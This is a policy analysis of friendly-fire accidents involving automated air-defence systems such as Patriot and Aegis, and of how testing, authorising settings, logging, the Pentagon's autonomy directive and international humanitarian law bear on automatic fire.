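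Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two IFF modes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) concludes that the battery therefore relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

Ground crew had checked that the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF was working before take-off. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the aircrew had no way of knowing that they needed to follow their procedures for flying without IFF.

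The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either. The crew's own check had a similar weakness, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it did not reply. Anyone who then took the missing reply as confirmation of the missile symbol was counting the same evidence twice.

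The crew would have had to get independent evidence from outside the battery, but its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. It also suspected that the poor connection explained the missing codes, so the late equipment may have weakened both the crew's picture of the airspace and the IFF check.

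The official sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army report, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute would have given the crew time to try calling the neighbouring battery, but in less than 10 seconds they could do little except trust the symbol or hold fire.

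Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado, because the board believed that the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. If the target had been a real missile, the same delay might have killed the crew on the ground. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms.

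### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After this accident, some commanders added a human check before Patriot could fire, without changing the software. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk near Karbala in central Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. To prepare the batteries, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He had either forgotten or did not know that they were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the missile killed the pilot of one of the jets.

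The order worked as consent to fire, although the person who gave it did not intend that. This kind of safeguard depends on everyone knowing which settings are active at the other end of the line. A display reading "ready will fire now" or a rule requiring a separate order to engage might have stopped the shot.

There are two accounts of why the computer reported a missile. According to a Washington Post article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference produced a false track. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the predicted point, searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

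The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the computer misread the jet's track, an IFF reply or a flight plan could have exposed the error. If the track came from interference, no check on the jet would have helped, because nobody was aiming at it. Someone would have had to check whether another radar or a satellite had also detected a missile. The Defense Science Board acknowledges that the available data are often too limited to establish exactly what failed.

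The crews had seen false tracks before. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery, as saying that operators saw false ballistic missiles and wondered whether they were real. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had targeted him, assumed the radar was hostile, and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. His warning equipment had detected a real radar but could not identify which side it belonged to.

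An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft, since the screen had shown a missile.

### What the investigators blamed

Central Command's inquiry into the Tornado emphasised the aircraft's IFF. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the crew that shot the aircraft down had followed the procedures and rules of engagement, and that nobody had been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among eight contributory factors. It thought they were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

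The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it for good. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". The batteries' largely automatic operation was also a poor fit for this war.

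Hawley led a separate assessment for Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence school. Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Designers had left operators the tasks that could not be automated, without checking whether people could do them. Operational tests had then shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test had checked this.

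Hawley thought Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made matters worse. The Army came to trust the system more while giving crews less training and filling important positions with less experienced people. Instructors drilled routines and spent little time on ambiguous cases. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators told him in 2004 that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, and he says his field can predict the kinds of errors far better than their number or timing. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had no stake in his prediction, also criticised crews' training and their trust in the software.

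### What changed and what did not

To address the hidden IFF fault, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. Either measure would probably have revealed the fault if it arose before the Tornado came within the battery's range.

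*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that the US Army gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe. It requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, which removes the ambiguity of an order to make launchers ready. With this feature, the tactical director's order on 2 April 2003 would not have fired anything by itself. It would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew approved that shot.

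The Army concluded that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement, so it also tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators to question the computer's classification.

Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and the new command post. The crews had not reached the intended standard, so the results cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the training. After a later test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded that Patriot needed more expertise than Army training provided.

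*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes what such expertise would require. Crews first need enough practice and feedback to handle routine operations well, and then confusing exercises in which the automation is wrong and nobody has warned them. A trial of this approach with soldiers from a Patriot unit went well. Afterwards, units could buy the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method and kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient.

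### When the crew misread correct data

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake from the one in the Patriot accidents when they shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but people in the combat information centre reported a descending military aircraft, and the captain ordered the shot.

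The Navy's inquiry found that a sailor had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at the airport, because the IFF equipment was still querying that area. Other crew members had come to expect an attack by an Iranian F-14 and interpreted later readings to fit. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

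The crew misread what the system showed but did not knowingly reject it, so Kahn and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the case as an example of bias against automation. A simple automatic function, such as an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, might have helped more than general advice to trust the computer.

A missed attack had also made the captain's decision harder. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired. The Navy afterwards stressed a captain's duty to defend the ship, which made a mistaken shot more likely. After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, which reduced that risk but made a missed attack more likely.

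### Flight 752 and a radar facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just left Tehran, and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and not realigned it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An error of 100 degrees makes an aircraft 10 kilometres away appear about 15 kilometres from its true position. An airliner climbing away from the airport could therefore look like something flying towards the capital.

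The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. He then fired without the approval his orders required. He had under a minute, and a senior commander said he made the final decision within 10 seconds. By this account the radar tracked a real object steadily, so looking longer at the same screen might not have exposed the error. Calling air traffic control or comparing the track with any correctly aligned radar would have exposed it.

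Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its report needs outside confirmation. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. It placed much of the responsibility on the higher-level officials who had left the airspace open while expecting an attack. Closing the airspace would have protected flight 752 even with a misaligned radar, a lost message and an operator who ignored his orders, because it was the only safeguard in this case that did not depend on the unit.

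A rule that requires approval is a weaker safeguard than a lock that enforces it. If the launcher had needed a code from headquarters to fire, the lost message would have prevented the shot. But the same lock would have left the unit defenceless against a real cruise missile whenever the radio failed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often each situation arises, and near a busy airport airliners far outnumber cruise missiles.

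### An attack that nobody shot at

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. They count this as a failure to tell the two drones apart.

That explanation is plausible but not settled. In the first days after the attack, some American officials told the press that confusion with the returning drone had delayed the response, while others said the attacker had flown too low for the base to detect it. If the crew saw the attacking drone and hesitated, they needed a better way to recognise their own drones, but if no sensor detected it, neither a faster operator nor a fully automatic weapon would have fired.

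Suppose the defenders missed the attack because they mistook the drone for a friendly one. Shooting down a friendly drone by mistake destroys a machine, while missing an attack on sleeping quarters kills people. If a commander judges the miss to be 100 times as bad, then under the formula for setting thresholds, the crew should fire whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 per cent. Holding fire when in doubt makes sense for crewed aircraft but is badly wrong here. The low threshold is safe only if the crew can be confident that the object is a drone and that the interceptor will not fall on anyone.

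A success rate that counts only the missiles a battery fired at leaves out any others it should have fired at. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 were successful and that the ninth probably was. The Arms Control Association points out that the Army's history of the campaign claims nine successes out of nine but does not fully explain why Patriot did not target several other missiles. Central Command said Patriot did not target six of them because of where they were going to land.

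### Friendly aircraft on their way home

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had struck the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Shortly afterwards the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but no one was killed or seriously injured, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025).

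TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic, and describes strain on the crews and their equipment. The Navy has a code word for a possible friendly-fire incident, "bittersweet", but Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw the danger too late for the word to help. An emergency call protects an aircraft only if someone recognises the mistake in time to hold fire or destroy the interceptor in flight.

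The Tornado, the F/A-18 over Iraq and the jets near the Gettysburg were all returning from missions. At Tower 22, a friendly aircraft was also returning. A returning aircraft flies towards the people defending its base, often while descending, much as an attacker would. Its IFF may have failed during the mission, and the defenders may be expecting the enemy to strike back.

This pattern suggests some fairly simple measures. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. The British board found that the Tornado had followed the published height and speed procedures, but that these did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. Planners can check a return route against those positions and ranges before the first flight. They can also have each aircraft answer an IFF query from a controller before it comes within range of its own side's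 weapons. Neither measure takes time away from the crew during an attack.

### Does training matter more than automation?

Patriot and Aegis can perform nearly the same functions automatically, but the Army and the Navy have run them very differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. The Army made automatic fire the default and taught a small crew to trust the system, while the Navy has several people identify each track and warns them that the equipment may be wrong.

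Some writers conclude that training and procedure matter more than the degree of automation. The two Patriot accidents partly support this, since the system shot at the Tornado with the crew's approval and at the F/A-18 automatically, and both shots were mistakes. The Tornado case fits well with Hawley's observation that a poorly trained crew turns a semi-automatic system into a fully automatic one.

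But the Tornado case also involved a good deal of automation. The computer classified the aircraft as a missile, and a person then approved the shot. The crew's control over firing did little good because they had almost no control over the classification. A person also approved the shot on the Vincennes, but there the crew had interpreted the track themselves and got it wrong.

Design also limits what training can achieve, because even a well-trained crew can use only the controls and information the designers provided, and Patriot's automatic mode doesn't provide much of either. Weapon Safe changed the degree of automation, and it addressed the ambiguous order of 2 April more reliably than a reminder to check the settings would have.

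The Navy's approach has also failed to prevent mistaken shootdowns, as the Vincennes and the Gettysburg show. The Navy may have hit friendly aircraft in a much smaller share of its engagements than Patriot did, but that share depends heavily on how much the enemy fires. In 2003, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. Warships in the Red Sea defeated hundreds of Houthi drones, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, so one lost jet would be less than 1 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, its rate would have been 0.2 per cent with the same crews and software. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that each system observed, how long it observed them, and how many had a working IFF.

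The evidence supports the narrower claim that a crew's approval doesn't give much protection unless the crew has time, independent information and practice in finding the machine wrong. Hawley and colleagues make a similar point when they define positive human control as a firing decision based on conscious problem-solving rather than on simply accepting the system's recommendation. An official can look for evidence of this practice in training records, for instance by checking how often crews refused a wrong recommendation when they did not know the exercise contained one.

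### The cases by failed safeguard

Most of the cases appear more than once in this table, because several safeguards failed together.

| Safeguard | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| IFF | The Tornado did not answer; a sailor on the Vincennes attributed another aircraft's code to the airliner |
| Classification rule | Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado |
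| Accurate radar picture | Patriot reported a ballistic missile where there was only an F/A-18; the radar that tracked flight 752 was misaligned |
| Contact with headquarters | The Tornado's attackers had only a radio relay; the report on flight 752 did not get through |
| Consent before firing | The order to ready the launchers fired at the F/A-18; the unit that shot down flight 752 fired without approval |
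| Human judgment of the target | The crews that shot down the Tornado, flight 655, flight 752 and the jet near the Truman all misidentified it |
| Separation of friendly or civilian flights | The Tornado's route ignored the Patriot batteries; Iran left its airspace open |
| Recognition of a real attack | Nobody fired at the drone that hit Tower 22, because they either confused it with a friendly one or did not detect it |

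The row on human judgment has the most entries, but this does not make people the weakest safeguard. Crews approve most shots at aircraft, so they will also approve most of the mistaken ones. There is rarely an inquiry when someone looks at a track and correctly holds fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Even the simplest figure, two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, is very uncertain. It is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. That range assumes the engagements were independent and alike, which they were not.

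Inquiries also cannot easily show how much each factor contributed. If 30 of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the war had lacked the Mode 1 codes, the battery behind any given accident would have had an even chance of being one of those 30, even if the codes made no difference. To find out whether missing codes raised the risk, investigators would also have to examine the batteries that never fired at a friendly aircraft.

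## Testing, authorising and changing the settings

After the Patriot accidents of 2003, investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Before authorising automatic fire, an official can ask for evidence, which should include realistic tests, a named person responsible for each zone and threshold, a record of changes, expiry times, a plan for lost communications, and usable logs.

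### How much a clean test proves

The 3/n rule for error-free trials follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fires by mistake with probability p each time a friendly aircraft passes. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

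The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A hundred passes without a mistake therefore show only that the mistake rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 such passes.

The rule also applies to length of time. To show that a battery would fire by mistake less than once a year, testers would have to run it for about three years without it doing so.

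A strict test can also reject a good system. A system that makes one mistake in 10,000 passes on average, ten times better than the requirement, has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 passes. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a mistake or two and running more passes, as long as they set both numbers beforehand.

| Mistakes allowed | Passes needed | Chance that a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes the test |
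|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

In each row, a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing.

If developers find a mistake, repair the software and continue the previous count, they lose this guarantee, because the repaired version is a different system. The same applies to updates. If a supplier changes the software every three months and testers manage 500 passes a month, each version gets 1,500 passes, which is only enough to show that the error rate is below 1 in 500.

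### Tests that resemble service

The formula assumes independent trials under the conditions the system will meet in service. If testers replay each of 100 recorded approaches 30 times, and the software produces the same output on every replay of a given approach, they have 100 trials, not 3,000.

Trials can miss mistakes that happen only in rare situations. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 returns with a broken IFF set, and the system fires at one in ten of those and never at any others, so it fires at 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft overall. Testers who fly 3,000 passes with working IFF will see no mistakes, but if they fly 300 with the IFF switched off, they should see about 30. It is therefore better to concentrate trials on situations that past inquiries found dangerous, and weight the results by how often each situation arises.

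If the safety case relies on a crew to stop mistaken shots, the tests have to include the crew. Suppose the software wrongly selects 1 in 100 friendly aircraft as targets, and its makers claim that operators catch nine out of ten of these errors, so that only 1 in 1,000 would be fired on. Testers stage 30 errors without warning the operators, who catch 27. That matches the claim, but operators who miss about a quarter of errors could also get this result, and they would let about 1 in 400 friendly aircraft be fired on.

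The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. It doesn't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A legislator can ask what threshold the department set for a particular system and how many trials support it.

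### Who may change a setting

A test result applies to the settings that the testers used. If they required at least 8 seconds of track before the system could fire, their result is weak evidence about a rule that requires only 5. An authorisation can therefore list the tested range of each setting and name the person who may change it within that range. For the invented battery that defends a town against rockets, authority over the settings might be divided like this:

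| Change | Who decides | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move the edge of a zone | The officer who owns the zone | Compare the new outline with current friendly positions and civilian sites |
| Require 7 seconds of track instead of 8, after tests with 6 to 10 | The commander who approved the rule | Run the new value on last month's recorded tracks and count the extra false alarms |
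| Require 5 seconds | The testing authority | New trials |
| Install new software | The testing authority | Repeat the old tests, then run new trials |

The record of each change should include the old and new values, the time, the reason, the approver's name and the expiry time. An armed force might require two people to approve a less cautious setting but let one person choose a more cautious one. Whether a change is more cautious depends on the action the setting controls. Raising the confidence threshold reduces mistaken shots by an interceptor, but for a siren it leaves more people without a warning.

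A record of changes would not have revealed the missing IFF codes in the battery that shot down the Tornado, because nobody had entered them. Catching that kind of error requires comparing the machine's actual settings with the authorised ones. A computer could do this at every change of shift and list the differences.

A setting should expire sooner if the facts behind it change quickly. The recorded position of a friendly battery may be wrong within hours, while the edge of a town may stay the same for years. Whoever authorises a setting also has to decide what happens if nobody renews it. An interceptor battery can go back to requiring consent for each shot. A siren should keep working and alert the staff that its authorisation has lapsed, because failing to sound is more dangerous than running on an expired setting.

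Suppliers can change a system too. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which military personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and requires developers to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used. That record would help an investigator work out why a new version classified an aircraft differently from the old one.

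Other recent guidance puts pressure on the people who approve weapons. A Pentagon memorandum reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* tells them to treat delays to counter-drone systems as an operational risk. They must reuse relevant test data and should give conditional or time-limited approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must document the reasons, but the published summary mentions no such duty for approvals.

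Reusing data and limiting approvals in time are both sensible, but another provision raises a difficulty. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. The Q-53 radar reported about nine times as many false targets near an air station as elsewhere, so moving a system to an airfield should count as a material change even if its settings stay the same. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance in November. That guidance appears to be this memorandum. Approvals that rely on it should state which copy they used.

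### When communications fail

A battery that loses contact with headquarters can continue under its last orders, stop firing automatically, or fire only in self-defence. The link's failure rate in ordinary hours can understate the risk of stopping automatic fire, because an enemy may jam the link before attacking. If the link is down for 1 per cent of ordinary hours but fails in half of all attacks, a battery that stops automatic fire whenever the link fails will leave the town it defends without automatic defence in half of all attacks.

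Continuing automatic fire indefinitely after the link is lost is also dangerous, because the battery no longer hears about ceasefires or returning aircraft. One compromise is to let automatic fire at rockets continue for a fixed period, perhaps an hour, but stop automatic fire at aircraft immediately, because the battery is less able to judge their intentions alone. Sirens can keep working on local radar data. Return fire can usually wait until the link comes back or a radio call arrives through another unit.

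The directive requires designers to plan for causes of failure including degraded communications and jamming. Testers can easily check the plan during an exercise by cutting the link without warning and observing what the machine and the crew do.

### Logs that can settle a dispute

British and American sources still disagree on whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to react or less than 10 seconds. A log of when the missile symbol appeared, when the label last changed and when the operator pressed the key would have settled this. For the F/A-18 shot down ten days later, investigators would also have needed the original radar detections to tell whether the false missile came from the jet's own track or from interference.

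A useful log records the detections as well as the finished track, the settings and software version in use, what the screen showed, what each person did, and the messages between units. The units' clocks have to agree. If the command post's clock runs 5 seconds ahead of the battery's, investigators may conclude that an order to hold fire came after the launch when it actually came before.

The log should include the occasions when nobody fired. Without them, investigators cannot tell how often crews correctly rejected a wrong recommendation, or whether a suspected cause was equally common in batteries that made no mistake. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, since the people on duty may have reason to want parts of it deleted. The directive calls for data that the relevant staff can audit and for data collection after a weapon enters service, but it leaves the details of an engagement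 log to other rules. A reviewer can test whether the logs are good enough by picking one engagement at random from the last exercise and asking the unit to reconstruct it second by second.

### The Pentagon's senior reviews

The directive's central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called it deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

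There is a good argument for the directive's use of the word "appropriate". If a person had to approve every shot, a base could hardly defend itself against mortar bombs, while a fixed rule loose enough for mortar bombs would be too loose for aircraft. But the word sets no clear limit that a critic could show a weapon has exceeded. The directive partly makes up for this with requirements that people can check, such as that the controls clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot batteries of 2 April 2003 would probably have failed that test, because an order to make launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire.

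Autonomous weapons without an exemption need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

At the first review, reviewers check that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there are suitable test plans, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they look for evidence that the training and controls work, that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment and use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

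An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Engineers must also test smaller changes to confirm that the safety features still work. Adding a new way to move between operating states, such as from standby to ready, may require retesting the whole system.

Retesting under the directive would be a valuable safeguard against a repeat of the second Patriot accident, but only if the department applied it to changes in procedures as well as software. In 2003, commanders created a new combination of states, automatic mode with launchers on standby, just by giving an order. It is unclear whether the directive would require a new test after such an order.

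The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* has since added provisions on notification of these waivers and on legal reviews.

The directive requires reviews, but Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). How strict the reviews are therefore depends on the officials who conduct them, and outsiders have little evidence to judge this by. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still not discussing the reviews publicly nine months after the revision.

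### The exemption for supervised defence

Many air defence systems do not need senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel" (equipment rather than people) in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must be protecting an occupied installation or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard. Phalanx and Patriot appear to qualify when they defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against missiles.

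The exemption makes sense for a gun that defends a crewed ship and has less than 7 seconds to stop a missile. But it depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage, and in 2003 Patriot killed three aircrew in aircraft it was not intended to engage. Even when a system's intended targets are materiel, officials should ask how often it mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile.

A second exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is not time-critical. This exemption is hard to reconcile with Larry Lewis's argument that armed forces should accept more risk to unmanned systems, because a commander who can accept losing a drone boat has more time to check what is approaching it.

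Exempt weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review. Department rules must also require the programme to document why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before it enters service. Legislators can ask for that document. Commanders must not use an exempt weapon for other purposes without specific approval.

Automatic return fire with guided rockets would not qualify, on a plain reading, because it strikes the launcher instead of intercepting the attack. The directive may not apply at all to ordinary shells, since it excludes unguided munitions. Shells, which are less accurate, could then avoid the review required for guided rockets.

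### The update ordered in 2026

The White House order of 5 June 2026 gave the department until 3 September to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text is still the latest that outsiders can check.

The department may have met the deadline without publishing the result, as with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but does not provide them.

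Some legislators are worried about the likely direction of the update. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new directive would prevent this, including when a person acts on an AI-recommended target. He also suggested that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident on an ally's territory to get the ally to restrict American bases. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules. Panel approval does not make them law.

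Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), written during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such weapons, argues that the change began earlier, with a January memorandum on AI that apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. But the White House ordered an update of the directive five months later, which suggests that the directive and its requirement were still in force.

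Some analysts want the update to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because the present directive does not apply to a radar or command post that only passes on reports, even if a battery has standing orders to fire at every location reported. However, the new definition would need a limit, or the computer that sounds a siren might need the same review as one that launches missiles.

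### The law when someone decides in advance

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already applies to automatic fire. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises its three main duties: distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. When a zone or threshold triggers fire, people have to largely fulfil these duties before they know when the system will fire or at what.

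Compliance with the principle of distinction depends heavily on the confidence threshold. A hostile howitzer that has just fired is a lawful target, but the radar may report a howitzer where there is none. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It gives no percentage, so a commander who authorises fire at 95 per cent confidence has to justify that figure. Whether it is justified depends partly on who will be at the location in the other 5 per cent of cases.

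Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Averaging the harm over a whole zone can hide a violation. Suppose a call-for-fire zone contains 40 places where a gun could stand, and five of them are next to houses where return fire would kill four civilians. The average over all 40 is half a death per shot, which a commander might accept for a gun that is shelling a brigade. But lawyers would usually apply the test to each shot, so the commander would have to be able to justify four deaths at each of those five places. It would be better to exclude those places from the zone or require a person's approval to fire on them.

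The longer a zone stays active, the less the commander knows about the people inside it. This weakens a possible argument for automatic fire, that the attack begins when the commander activates the zone and so one judgment covers every shot that follows.

Even after the decision to attack, the Additional Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If families return to a wood at noon, a computer that only compares coordinates cannot detect them, so someone has to watch the zone and be able to switch the zone off. The duty extends only to what is feasible, which depends partly on the time available. An army can hardly call a check unfeasible when its time budget for return fire leaves 142 seconds for one, but a crew with 2 seconds to stop an interceptor has a much stronger case.

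According to A News, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. With a zone, the commander has already weighed civilian lives, so the computer does not have to. The more serious doubt is whether that judgment still holds when the computer acts on it. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and an attack breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Recording who owns each zone does not settle who is legally responsible, but it makes it harder for anyone involved to deny having made the decision.

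### What governments and campaigners want

Governments disagree more about whether new rules are needed than about the principle that people remain responsible. The US position, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) examines, relies on human judgment and existing law. Britain's military standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, so the British and American standards are both flexible in practice. Like the US, Britain has argued in the past that existing law is enough. Russia also sees no need for new rules, and the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes Russia's idea of human oversight as minimalist.

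China has proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed the features of "unacceptable" weapons, including that nobody can intervene at any stage and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A battery with a working stop control would not fit that description, even if its crew had only 2 seconds to use it. In February 2026, China, Russia, the United States and Israel all declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

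The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The restrictions, which it set out in 2021, include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, as well as supervision by people who can intervene in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others.

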